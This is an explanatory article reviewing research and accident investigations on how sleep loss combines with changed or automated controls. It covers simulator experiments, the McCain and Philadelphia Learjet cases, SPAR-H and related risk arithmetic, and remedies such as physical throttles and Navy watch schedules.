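The result is striking, but each student faced only one wrong diagnosis. The researchers used analysis of variance, which is not ideal for yes-or-no outcomes, and reported p < 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time if sleep loss had no effect. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.04. If one of the seven daytime students had caught the mistake, that test would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

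The students were also only mildly impaired. Their average reaction time on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test was 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day. They did feel sleepy, rating themselves 4.67 on a seven-point scale at night and 2.44 by day. People who sleep six hours a night for two weeks hardly notice that they are getting worse, so they might see less reason to be careful. This is a guess, since the Berlin researchers tested only a single long night.

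### What happened when the aid was switched off

The more automated aid protected tired students better while it was running. Students who had it found faults as quickly at night as by day, whereas those with the simpler aid were slower at night in their first aided block. Both groups still responded more slowly to a side task at night and rated their workload higher.

In the last block the students had to diagnose faults by themselves again. Those who had used the more automated aid took considerably longer to find faults at night than by day, while those who had used the simpler aid had no more trouble returning to manual work at night. Bainbridge had argued that automation leaves people less prepared to take over, and here the effect was larger when they were short of sleep. The statistical support is thin, though, because the interaction only just reached significance for fault-finding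 time (p = 0.05) and fell short of it for keeping the oxygen within limits.

This block came closer to an interface change than anything else in the experiments described here, because losing the aid changed the configuration in the middle of a job. But the students had trained in manual mode and used it a few hours earlier, whereas an operator whose panel has changed has had no practice with the new one.

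The effect of fatigue depended on what the students had to do. Tired students were better at rejecting bad advice when they had the readings in front of them and a reason to look, but worse at doing the job alone after the machine had been doing most of it. Their performance in the last block is a reason not to conclude from the wrong diagnosis that tired people can safely supervise automation.

### Five in the morning without a sleepless night

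In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues studied whether people who have not been kept awake also check more when their body clock is low. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had reported this tendency in sleep-deprived people in the Berlin work. NASA funded the study because astronauts on long missions may have to deal with failed automation when they are tired.

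Forty-nine people used the life-support simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., two or three days after about an hour of training. Nobody had to stay up all night, but the 5 a.m. group may have slept less than usual. The 5 a.m. group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. The first time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, they also took more steps to confirm it than they had for a correct one, but the 5 p.m. group did not.

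But the extra steps didn't lead to better diagnoses. The share of each person's attempted repairs that were correct averaged 0.89 when the aid was right and 0.17 when it was wrong, with no significant difference between the early and late groups. Clegg and colleagues write that the extra monitoring served the 5 a.m. group well, which is true of their thoroughness but not their accuracy. This experiment supports the Berlin finding that tired people check more, but not the finding that they catch more of the machine's errors. One possible reason is that these volunteers had far less training and may not have known how to interpret the readings they looked up.

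Every fault in this simulation turned a master alarm from green to red. The researchers included the alarm so that tired people would not miss a fault simply because they had failed to look. The alarm worked, and the two groups took almost the same time to respond, 6.71 seconds at 5 a.m. and 6.79 seconds at 5 p.m.

In a different program, 47 of the volunteers had to do four tasks at once, including tracking a target and watching for lights and stuck gauges, with no master alarm. At 5 a.m. they noticed 64% of the red lights, compared with 85% at 5 p.m., and the drop appeared only when the tracking task was hard. Their performance on the other tasks did not drop significantly. Other people had rated the monitoring task as boring and unimportant, so the result matches the compensatory control model's prediction that people at their low point neglect the tasks that seem least important.

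The missed red lights are more relevant to the McCain and Citation accidents than the well-handled alarms, because both crews depended on displays that were easy to overlook. Experimenters who announce every fault with an alarm help their volunteers notice the problem, which those crews failed to do.

### Trust and confidence over 24 hours

The longest test of a visual aid on people doing their own jobs had results consistent with the Berlin experiment on trust. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 service members trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. They searched simulated images at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, for up to three hours each time, with no naps or caffeine. In all but one session, a computer aid circled possible targets,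 sometimes wrongly.

With the aid, participants detected targets about as accurately after a night awake as before it. But they trusted the aid less as the hours went by, and their confidence became less reliable as a sign of whether they were right. In real operations, these confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or destroy a threat. An operator who finds as many targets at dawn, but is as confident about false targets as about real ones, could still cause a serious mistake.

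Smith and colleagues could not separate fatigue from experience with the aid, because both increased with each session. By the last session, people had been awake longest and had also seen the most false alarms, which can damage trust even in rested people. The experiment also doesn't show that the aid protected performance. Everyone did their one unaided session early, while they were fresh, so unaided detection might have held up overnight too.

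### Sixty hours awake with paper and electronic charts

The Norwegian navy was replacing fast patrol boats, whose crews navigated by paper chart, with a new class that had electronic charts and a smaller bridge team. Kristian Gould studied this change in *Faster, better, safer* (2009). Navigators stayed awake for 60 hours while working in full-size bridge simulators. Thirteen took part, but only five completed both test weeks, one using paper charts and the other electronic charts. The test weeks were ten weeks apart, and each included ten 55-minute routes.

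In an earlier experiment with rested cadets, teams with electronic charts strayed an average of 49 metres from their planned course, compared with 104 metres for teams with paper charts. The sleep-deprived navigators also kept to their course better with electronic charts, and 60 hours awake did not significantly worsen their course-keeping with either kind of chart.

However, they slowed down when sleepy, and slowed proportionally more with electronic charts. They also got worse at their side task, spotting and recording other ships, by about the same amount with both kinds of chart. This again fits the compensatory control model, since they stayed on course but let speed and lookout suffer.

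Slowing down works only for people who can set their own pace. Sauer cites research from 1959 in which sleep-deprived people made more errors when the task set the pace than when they set it themselves. A navigator in a simulator can slow down, but the UPS first officer at Birmingham had to make her calls at the pace of the descent.

Electronic charts may also have made it harder for tired navigators to stay awake. Brain recordings after 52 hours awake showed more episodes of brief sleep with electronic charts than with paper. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few navigators, Gould could easily have missed a real one. Gould points out that navigators usually sit to use electronic charts but stand to use paper ones, and that paper requires more talking. Standing and talking both help people stay awake. If the effect is real, electronic charts make navigation easier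 but also remove some of the activity that keeps a tired crew alert.

The simulated boats and speeds also differed between the two kinds of chart, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the interface. Gould allowed the navigators their usual coffee and tobacco, as at sea, which may have hidden some effects of sleep loss. But a simulator can also exaggerate those effects. Gould cites an experiment in which helicopter pilots kept awake for 40 hours lost much less of their skill in real flight than in a simulator, possibly because real danger is more motivating.

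### What the pooled studies say

Because these experiments are so small, the wider research on sleep loss is useful, although most of it did not vary the interface. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) statistically combined the results of many studies of people kept awake for less than 48 hours. According to Clegg and colleagues, it showed that simple monitoring, like the red-light task, is among the tasks most disrupted by fatigue.

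Wickens, Hutchins, Laux and Sebok then did a meta-analysis of how sleep loss affects more complex work. Clegg and colleagues, two of whom worked on it, report that sleep loss harmed performance on complex thinking and multitasking considerably less than on simple reaction and vigilance tests. The harm was about three times as large during the body clock's night as during its day. Performance on complex tasks kept falling with more hours awake and more nights of short sleep, and fell further when people had four hours or less in bed.

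Given this threefold difference, a sleepless night that lowers a person's score on some test by 5 points in the daytime might lower it by around 15 in the early hours. Sauer's volunteers began work at nine in the morning, so they may have avoided most of the harm that a sleepless night can do. The Berlin students worked from four until eight in the morning, which is a harder test and closer to the time of the McCain, Perm and Birmingham accidents.

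The result on complex tasks isn't necessarily good news for control rooms and cockpits, because a complex response usually depends on a simple one. Clegg and colleagues divide the handling of failed automation into monitoring, detecting the failure, diagnosing it and managing it, and they expect fatigue to do most of its harm in the early steps. For example, an operator who could diagnose a stopped pump at 5 a.m. won't do so if she hasn't noticed that it has stopped.

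Wickens, Laux and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of sleep restriction, sleep inertia, and overload on complex cognitive performance*, had earlier pooled studies of short sleep and of grogginess on waking. They were considering a fatigued operator who has little to do until the automation fails and then suddenly has too much. Experiments with frequent faults leave out the quiet period, when a tired person is most likely to fall asleep.

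The complex tasks may also be too orderly. The Berlin students learned eight possible faults and how to tell them apart, so they could diagnose each one by applying known rules. Harrison and Horne's review found that performance on this kind of task held up after sleep loss. No list of faults in these simulations included a control whose function had changed, which would require people to abandon a plan.

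### The experiment nobody seems to have done

None of these researchers let people use an interface until their actions were automatic, then changed the interface and compared tired people with rested ones. There appears to be no such published experiment, although an obscure or unpublished one may exist. The table shows what the researchers varied instead.

| Experiment | People | Fatigue | Difference in the interface | Where the harm appeared |
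|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer | 16 | One night without sleep | Open or locked panels | Less monitoring; slower alarm responses with locked panels; poorer diagnosis with open ones |
| Berlin | 32 | Over 20 hours awake | Aid that only diagnosed, or also repaired | Side task; fault-finding after losing the more automated aid |
| Clegg and colleagues | 49 | Body-clock low only | Aid that was right, wrong or absent | Missed lights in a separate multitasking test |
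| Smith and colleagues | 36 | About 24 hours awake | Aid present or absent, but always present at night | Trust in the aid; accuracy of confidence |
| Gould | 13, of whom 5 did both weeks | 60 hours awake | Paper or electronic charts | Speed; lookout for other ships |

The closest experiment is a small pilot study, *Strategy development pilot study of sleep-restricted operators using small satellites with displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018). Participants controlled small satellites using a display that added cues about how the satellites were moving. Those who were well rested in their first session made better use of the added cues. Schneider and colleagues suggest that rest helped these participants understand the task better, and recommend that operators rest before and after training.

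This fits the experiment on habit in which people who trained without sleep knew less about what they had been taught. However, the satellite operators were learning a new task and had no old method to unlearn.

Another study may have come closer still to varying sleep loss and the interface together. Mass General Brigham's *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors on Automation* is a registry entry for a completed study of 22 people. TRACLabs' *Automation Countermeasures for Fatigue* describes what seems to be the same project, in which sleep-deprived operators supervised Robonaut 2, a humanoid NASA robot, on a simulated planetary mission. The researchers were also developing automation that would adapt to counter the effects of sleep loss. Such automation could change what operators see or do when they are least able to learn something new.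 Neither description gives results, and the researchers do not seem to have published them elsewhere.

An experiment that tested tired, experienced operators on a changed panel would probably find more harm than the existing ones did. Most volunteers in the life-support simulations had only a few hours of practice, so they had no long-standing habits for a new panel to trigger. They also expected faults. In the Berlin study, one occurred about every seven minutes, and the researchers had warned the students to check the aid. In a real control room, nothing may go wrong for weeks, so a tired operator has little reason to wonder whether the lower-left button still silences the alarm.

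## How can anyone tell that two factors combined?

Without an experiment on tired, experienced operators at a changed panel, an investigator can't look up how often that combination leads to trouble. The investigator has only the evidence that survived one event. That evidence may show whether the operator was impaired and whether the error is a kind that impairment produces. It is harder to work out what a rested operator would have done, or what the same tired operator would have done with the old controls.

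### Evidence that the operator was impaired

The strongest evidence of impairment is a measurement taken from the person, such as the blood sample from the Ford driver in Philadelphia. Investigators' reconstructions of sleep from phone records and interviews are weaker evidence, and a work schedule is weaker still because it shows only the most someone could have slept. The two UPS pilots had about the same time off before their last night on duty, but the captain had much longer opportunities to sleep. An investigator with only the roster would have judged them equally rested.

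Even proof that an operator was impaired doesn't show that the impairment contributed to the accident. In February 2023 an air ambulance broke up in flight over Nevada, killing all five people aboard. FLYING's *NTSB Final Report Points to Breakup in Fatal Air Ambulance Crash* reports that an autopsy found a brain tumour in the pilot, which "may have contributed" to his disorientation. He was also flying at night in cloud, which can disorient a healthy pilot.

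### Whether the error fits

Sleep loss causes lapses of attention and makes people slow to give up a plan that has stopped working. Fatigue is a poor explanation for an error that shows neither effect. By the same reasoning, fatigue is unlikely to have caused the McCain sailors' belief about the red button, and lack of oxygen is unlikely to have caused the Helios crew's first misreading of the horn.

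A match is less informative, because rested people make the same errors. Suppose that an investigator thinks, before considering the error itself, that there is one chance in four that the operator was tired. In the invented figures used earlier, a tired operator fails to catch three slips in ten and a rested one fails to catch one in ten. Learning that she failed to catch this slip raises the chance that she was tired to one in two:

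(0.25 × 0.3) ÷ (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.5

Investigators use the phrase "consistent with" for such a match. In a report on another aircraft that broke up in flight, the NTSB called the aircraft's track "consistent with the known effects of spatial disorientation". The report leaves open whether disorientation started the pilots' difficulties or resulted from what they took to be an instrument problem.

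### Taking away one condition at a time

The remaining tests are counterfactual, meaning that they ask what would have happened if one condition had been different.

| Would a rested operator have failed on the new panel? | Would the tired operator have failed on the old panel? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The accident needed both conditions |
| Yes | No | The new panel was enough |
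| No | Yes | The tiredness was enough |
| Yes | Yes | Either condition was enough, or neither mattered |

Nobody can observe these answers, but other people's experience can make one of them more likely. The Citation pilot pressed the wrong autopilot buttons in an ordinary lesson, and instructors in Denver saw other Russian pilots struggle with the attitude indicator. Both are evidence that the interface could mislead someone who wasn't impaired. Evidence about tired people on the old equipment is harder to find, because they usually finished the shift without an accident and nobody investigated.

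In the invented figures, tired operators made 30 uncaught slips on the changed panel. One would have happened anyway, 2 needed only the tiredness, and 9 needed only the new panel. The other 18 needed both, assuming that there were no slips that tiredness alone and the new panel alone would each have caused. An investigator who always blamed the combination would therefore be right in three cases out of five, and might find nothing at the scene to distinguish those cases from the rest.

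### The Philadelphia Learjet

These tests can settle little when evidence is missing, as in a crash that the NTSB is still investigating. At 18:06 on 31 January 2025, a Learjet 55 air ambulance took off from Northeast Philadelphia Airport and climbed into cloud 400 feet above the ground. It reached about 1,650 feet, rolled left and dived into a neighbourhood about a minute after take-off, killing all six people aboard and two on the ground. The NTSB opened its docket, the public file of evidence, on 18 August 2026 but had not published a probable cause by early December. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Human error, gaps in FAA oversight seen as possible factors* (2026) reports that the final review can take up to six months.

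Fatigue is suspected because the pilots had flown several legs on each of the four days before the crash, but this schedule does not establish how long either man slept.

The evidence about the aircraft is more precise. Pitch trim adjusts the tail to hold the nose at a chosen angle, so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. AIN's *NTSB Releases Docket Info on Philadelphia Learjet Medevac Accident* gives the setting as 3.97 on a scale from 1 (fully nose-down) to 11 (fully nose-up). The checklist called for 5.6, and the normal take-off range is 4 to 8. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the pilots would have needed up to 50 pounds of force on the controls during take-off and 12 pounds in level flight.

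Arthur Alan Wolk, an aviation lawyer and pilot, told the newspaper that impact damage makes the parts hard to interpret, and that the pilot could have corrected the trim with a switch. NTSB investigators took the trim mechanism apart and concluded that it was still in the position it held immediately before impact. But that doesn't establish its position at take-off, because a pilot could have moved the trim during flight.

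The wrong trim is also an imperfect example of an interface change. It changed how the aircraft responded to a pull on the controls, much as the misplaced selector on the Helios flight changed how the pressurisation system worked, but the controls themselves were the usual ones. There were other sources of unfamiliarity. The second-in-command's training report noted that his lack of recent experience in a similar Learjet "was evident", and neither pilot had flown in or out of this airport before.

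The somatogravic illusion, as in the Atlas Air crash, is an explanation that requires neither fatigue nor a wrong trim setting. The NTSB calculated that at 18:07:01 the nose was 18.6 degrees below the horizon, while the forces on the pilots would have felt like a climb at 23.7 degrees. A rested crew with correct trim would have felt much the same in an aircraft accelerating that way. Carbon dioxide could also have impaired the crew. Investigators recovered a carbon dioxide cylinder with a fractured valve stem, and the gas has incapacitated flight crews before, but the NTSB has not said whether it believes there was a leak before the crash.

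A recording of the pilots' voices might have helped to separate these explanations, but Godlewski reports in *NTSB Releases New Details on Fatal Philadelphia Learjet Crash* that the cockpit voice recorder had probably not worked for several years. For now, the claim that fatigue and the trim setting combined is a guess that fits the evidence no better than the illusion explanation does.

### Judging after the crash

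Investigators also begin knowing that the flight ended badly, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had read how the war ended gave that ending a higher likelihood than those who had not. Asking them to answer as if they didn't know the ending did not remove the effect.

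After a joint failure, hindsight bias can make both the tiring roster and the awkward panel look like obvious warnings. People also offer explanations quickly. A different Learjet crashed in Florida on 1 November 2026, killing nine people. Two days later, the New York Post published an interview in which the head of a charter-booking company suggested "get-there-itis", the pressure to complete a planned trip, as an explanation. IBTimes UK's *Learjet Expert Reveals 'Get-There-Itis' as Possible Pilot Mistake Behind Fatal Florida Crash* (2026) notes that he admitted he did not know what had motivated the pilots.

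Investigators can protect some judgements from hindsight by withholding the outcome from the people making them. The Perm investigators did this with the psychologists who assessed the captain's records. An agency could do the same with rosters by mixing the accident crew's last four days with those of crews who landed safely and asking a fatigue specialist to pick out the worrying ones. If the specialist didn't pick out the accident crew's roster, it would be weak evidence of fatigue.

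That exercise requires data on uneventful trips. For each accident, researchers would need to choose several ordinary shifts at the same site and reconstruct the operators' sleep as carefully as they did for the accident. Otherwise they would find more fatigue before accidents partly because they had looked harder for it.

Accident records alone can show only whether fatigue and changed controls together raise risk by more than the product of their separate effects. If the two risks multiply, tired operators should account for the same share of accidents on changed panels as on familiar ones. A larger share on changed panels would mean that the combined risk is higher than multiplying predicts. This test works only if tired operators are no more likely than rested ones to meet changed controls. That may well not hold in practice, since a company that installs new equipment overnight gives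 it first to the night shift, whose operators are more likely to be tired.

Some researchers have looked for such patterns in existing records. *Performance Shaping Factor Dependency Assessment Based on International Civil Aviation Accident Report* (2024) proposes a way to identify dependencies between factors from accident reports. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* uses factor analysis, a statistical method for finding things that tend to occur together, to identify combinations that raise the chance of error by more than the factors would alone. A method that relies on accident reports also relies on the investigators' judgements, including any hindsight bias. If investigators tend to mention fatigue whenever they find a confusing display, the two will look connected.

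### How SPAR-H puts a number on it

Analysts assessing a nuclear plant's safety must estimate, before any accident, how often operators will fail at a task, including under bad conditions. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005 as NUREG/CR-6883. The analyst first classifies the task as an action, such as pressing a button, which has a base error rate of 0.001, or a diagnosis, which has a base error rate of 0.01. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, which are conditions that make error more or less likely, and multiplies the base rate by a number for each factor.

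Three of the eight factors bear on the control-room operator:

| Factor | Rating | Multiplier for an action |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for duty | Degraded | 5 |
| Ergonomics, including the interface | Poor | 10 |
| Experience and training | Low | 3 |

If she is tired and the panel is poor, SPAR-H gives her a chance of error of 1 in 20:

0.001 × 5 × 10 = 0.05

An analyst could instead add the increases. Degraded fitness adds 4 times the base rate and the poor interface adds 9 times, so her chance of error would be about 1 in 71:

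0.001 × (1 + 4 + 9) = 0.014

Whether the factors are multiplied or added greatly affects how much a remedy seems to be worth. Under either rule, a rested operator on the poor panel has an error rate of 0.01. Replacing the tired operator with a rested one therefore lowers the error rate by 0.04 if the factors multiply, but by only 0.004 if they add. A manager deciding whether to pay for an extra relief operator would see a tenfold difference in the benefit that comes entirely from the choice of rule.

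Now suppose that she also has little training on the new panel. Multiplying gives 0.001 × 150 = 0.15, while adding gives 0.016. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H applies a correction, because multiplying can produce a probability greater than 1. A diagnosis shows the problem. Its base rate is ten times higher, and the multiplier for low training is 10 instead of 3, so the same three ratings would give 0.01 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 5. The corrected probability is

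(N × C) ÷ (N × (C − 1) + 1)

where N is the base rate and C is the product of the multipliers. For the operator's button press, this is 0.15 ÷ 1.149, or about 0.13. For the diagnosis it is about 0.83. The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, which is why the result never reaches 1.

These figures are less exact than they look. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, note that it is unclear from the method's source documents where the multipliers came from. Most trace back to a 1983 handbook of human error rates for nuclear plants. The estimates depend as much on the analyst's ratings as on the multipliers. Rating the panel "misleading" instead of "poor" would make its multiplier 50 and raise the first estimate from 0.05 to 0.25.

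SPAR-H also has no factor for interface change. An analyst might reasonably rate a clear, well-labelled new panel as "good", which halves the estimated error rate, even for an operator who has used the old layout for six years and is working their first night with the new one.

### Add or multiply?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later paid for a review of how such methods combine factors, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023). Baweja, Coles and colleagues examined several methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them. The developers gave no strong mathematical reason for multiplying, and described it mainly as a convention of the field that tends to produce cautious, higher estimates.

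The review's experiments on combined conditions, such as heat with noise, had mixed results but generally suggested that the effects add. They very rarely found a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. Yet all but one of the developers believed that factors influence each other. Baweja and colleagues concluded that the question is open and suggested experiments that vary three factors at a time.

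The evidence that the effects of separate factors add is of limited use here, because heat and noise differ greatly from a tired operator reaching for a button that has moved. Sauer's life-support experiment came closer. In it, sleep loss and locked panels together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects on one side task, and less than that sum on another.

Whether to add or multiply two risks depends on how the failure happens. Baweja and colleagues write that adding suits independent factors, while multiplying may suit factors that are not independent, but this seems too simple. In the invented example, the panel and the tiredness act independently, yet their effects multiply because harm requires both a slip and a missed correction. If tiredness instead made her sleep through the alarm, while the panel made her press the wrong button when awake, each would cause its own accidents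 and the risks would roughly add. The same two conditions could combine in both ways.

The Commission's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, uses both rules:

P = [1 − (1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)(1 − B₃)] × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

The B terms are error probabilities for three basic conditions: poor information, a complex task and an unfamiliar scenario. The W terms are weights for up to 17 other conditions, and R allows for the chance of recovering from the error. Mental fatigue and interface quality are both among the 17, so their increases add, by the rule that gave 0.014 above. But if the analyst treats the rearranged panel as an unfamiliar scenario, its effect is included in a B term, which fatigue then multiplies. The method can therefore give different results for the same night, depending on how the analyst classifies the new panel.

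The method has more data behind it than most. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra sort human error data from simulators, plant operations and laboratory studies into 27 tables, one of which covers combined factors. They warn that many older methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. But better data doesn't fix the problem with the arithmetic. When Baweja and colleagues simulated the newer method, its error probabilities exceeded 1 in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of failure.

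### Predicting errors from old habits

Bolton, Riabova and colleagues, in *Negative Transfer in Task-based Human Reliability Analysis*, address the gap that SPAR-H leaves by including the old habit in the prediction. They write the new task as a formal model, which lists each step and the conditions that trigger it, and they keep the replaced steps in the model. A computer program then simulates the task many times and, at each point, calculates a similarity, the share of the old action's trigger conditions that are present. For example, the triggers for pressing the lower-left button might have been an alarm, a button in that position and a label reading "silence". If only the label has changed, the similarity is two-thirds.

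The program uses this similarity to lower a score for how well the circumstances support the operator. The score adds up ratings of −1, 0 or 1 for nine conditions, including procedures, training and time of day, so its maximum is 9. A change that leaves the old cue fully intact can lower the score by up to 2 points. The probability of a planning error then follows from the score, S:

P = 10^(0.0052 S² − 0.2828 S + 0.4019 − 2)

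The error rate is about 1.9 per 10,000 opportunities at a score of 9 and about 4.8 at a score of 7. When the program draws such an error, the simulated operator performs the old action.

Bolton and colleagues tested the method against an experiment by Besnard and Cacitti, in which ten people used four keys to sort fruit on a screen and the experimenters then swapped what the keys did.

| Average errors per person | Original keys | Swapped keys |
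|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.84 | 2.29 |
| Observed | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Bolton and colleagues call the predictions accurate, and the prediction for the swapped keys is almost exact. But the method overestimated errors with the original keys, so it predicted that the swap would raise errors by about a quarter when they actually tripled. The size of the increase is what matters to anyone deciding whether to rearrange a panel. They also report that observed errors after the swap ranged from 2 to 15. If all ten people made at least two errors and one made 15, the average would be at least 3.3, so either the range or the reported average must be wrong. They say that this was the only published study they could find on error rates and negative transfer, and they plan a test with medical records software.

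Bolton and colleagues' formula can combine a changed control with a bad time of day, although they did not try this. Moving the time-of-day rating from best to worst lowers the score by 2 points, the same amount as swapping the keys.

| Circumstances | Score | Planning errors per 10,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Good hour, familiar control | 9 | 1.9 |
| Bad hour or changed control | 7 | 4.8 |
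| Bad hour and changed control | 5 | 13.1 |

Adding the two increases would give 7.6 and multiplying the two ratios would give about 11.9, so the formula's combined effect is slightly worse than multiplication would give. The excess comes from the shape of a curve that other researchers fitted to a large database of human error rates. Time of day is also a crude stand-in for fatigue, since an operator who had slept all afternoon would get the same score as one who had been awake for 22 hours.

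## Which measures lower the combined risk?

The risk formulas disagree about how tiredness and a changed panel combine. If harm requires both a slip and a missed correction, the invented figures used earlier show how much each remedy could help. A tired operator on the changed panel had 30 uncaught slips per 10,000 actions. A good night's sleep lowers that to 10, a familiar panel lowers it to 3, and both together lower it to 1. Sleep therefore prevents 20 uncaught slips on the changed panel but only 2 on the familiar one. Once the panel has been fixed, a better roster would help much less, at least with this kind of error.

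Nobody seems to have tested any remedy on people who were both impaired and facing changed controls, so the size of any effect on the combined risk is unknown. There is evidence that some measures improve sleep, make a control clearer or stop a car, but whether they also lower the combined risk is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Clearer controls

In August 2019 the US Navy said it would put physical throttles back on destroyers that had the McCain's touch-screen system. According to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Navy engineers had surveyed the fleet, and physical throttles were probably the most common request. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship acquisition programmes, called the old design "overly complex". He also said no Navy specification governed bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot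 of influence over it.

The NTSB, quoted in the trade publication Naval Technology, argues for levers because an operator can see or feel whether the two throttles are working together. Levers might therefore have exposed the McCain's mismatched throttles sooner, even to a tired sailor. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on sailors' preferences and the investigators' reasoning, and there seems to be no published comparison of errors with levers and touch screens. Levers also would not have prevented the first error on the McCain, the accidental transfer of steering.

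The cost of the throttles alone is unclear. Army Recognition's *Northrop Grumman to procure integrated bridge and navigation systems* (2020) describes a $27.4 million contract change, but that paid for whole bridge systems and engineering work as well as throttle kits. Galinis thought the Navy could fit a kit without waiting for a ship's major maintenance period.

The Navy planned its first installation of physical throttles for the summer of 2020. In May 2023, sailors from the USS Fitzgerald were still training ashore for a console they expected to receive the following year (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). DDG-128, the first newly built destroyer due to have the throttles, has since passed its sea trials, according to SlashGear's *The US Navy Is Modernizing Its Arleigh Burke Destroyers*. The Navy does not seem to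 have published a count of converted ships.

Meanwhile the Navy has begun installing another system on its destroyers, control software originally developed for aircraft carriers. The USS Delbert D. Black was the first destroyer to receive it, in 2025. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) quotes the head of the training team as saying that its "look and feel" differs from what these crews are used to, so they face an interface change even if the new controls are better. The Navy wants this software to become the common system across its ships, which should eventually make it easier for sailors to move between them. Until then, the fleet will have several kinds of console, and a sailor on loan, like the two from the Antietam, may find an unfamiliar one.

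Design standards can improve controls without making them familiar to the crew. After the McCain collision, the NTSB recommended that the Navy apply ASTM F1166, a standard for designing marine equipment around its users, when it modernises systems such as steering. A panel could meet such a standard and still have its pump button where the old panel had its silence button, so the designer also needs to know what the crew used before. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, then the Navy's chief engineer, gave the example of a sailor who has to hunt for the ship's heading on every new screen.

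Two-step confirmation costs less than new hardware and addresses the McCain's first error. In the normal steering mode, people at both stations had to agree to a transfer. According to Naval Technology, the NTSB asked the Navy to order destroyers with this system to use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. Confirmation takes a few seconds and a second person's attention. The main objection is that people who confirm the same request every day stop reading it. In the invented example, a colleague who stopped half of the tired operator's remaining slips would cut them from 30 to 15, but one who confirmed by reflex would leave them at 30. Commander Sanchez avoided the normal mode partly because he distrusted the automated functions, and captains will be tempted to ignore the rule unless it also addresses that distrust.

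Car manufacturers are also bringing back physical controls. Volkswagen has promised buttons for the main functions, and Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, began considering physical controls for common functions in 2026. The main argument is that drivers can use a button without looking at it for long. Nobody seems to have measured whether physical controls help tired drivers more than rested ones, and drivers used to a touch screen will have to learn the buttons.

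### Watch schedules and sleep

Sailors name a watch schedule by its hours on and off duty. Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between schedules.

| Schedule (hours on/off) | Watch hours per day | Break between watches | Same clock times every day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/9 | 6 | 9 hours | Yes |
| 6/6 | 12 | 6 hours | Yes |
| 5/10 | 8 | 10 hours | No |
| 5/15 | 6 | 15 hours | No, each watch starts 4 hours earlier |

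A sailor on 6/6 cannot get seven hours of unbroken sleep. *The effect of split sleep schedules (6h-on/6h-off) on neurobehavioural performance* describes a laboratory test in which 16 volunteers had five hours in bed during each six-hour break. A ship's crew would probably get less, because they must also eat, wash and do maintenance in those breaks. On 3/9, a seven-hour sleep fits into one break, at the same time every day. But whoever has the watch that starts at 03:00 may have to go to bed in the early evening, when the body clock makes it hard to fall asleep.

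Regular sleep times matter as well as the total amount of sleep. Researchers followed 77 crew members on the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz who worked a 5/10 schedule that repeated every three days. They slept about seven hours a day on average, but on two of the three days they typically got only four hours of sleep, followed by about 20 or 22 hours awake. They reported excessive fatigue, and their reaction times and lapses were significantly worse than those of people on schedules matched to the body clock.

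A better schedule doesn't make up for too little sleep. *Sleep and performance in simulated Navy watch schedules* (Skornyakov, Shattuck and colleagues, 2017) compared a 3/9 schedule (three hours on watch, nine off) with a 5/15 schedule (five on, fifteen off) in a laboratory. Participants slept an average of 5.6 hours per watch day, and their vigilance worsened over the days. Vigilance varied more on 5/15, so the advantage of 3/9 was steadier performance.

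After the 2017 collisions, the Navy required watches at fixed times. Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to do a better job managing fatigue among sleep-deprived sailors* (2021) reports that the Navy also told captains to ensure sailors got at least seven hours of sleep and to limit shifts to eight hours and workdays to twelve. Only 40% of surface ships had implemented the sleep minimum when Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the policy.

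GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) estimated from a 2020 survey that 14% of officers had slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, while 67% had slept five hours or less. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) gives an average of 5.25 hours for the surface force, against a standard of at least 7.5 hours available for sleep. The earlier figures come from a survey of officers and the later one from the Navy's own assessment of the whole force, so they can't show whether sleep has improved. Both five hours and 5.25 hours are in the range where the performance of Van Dongen's volunteers kept declining for two weeks.

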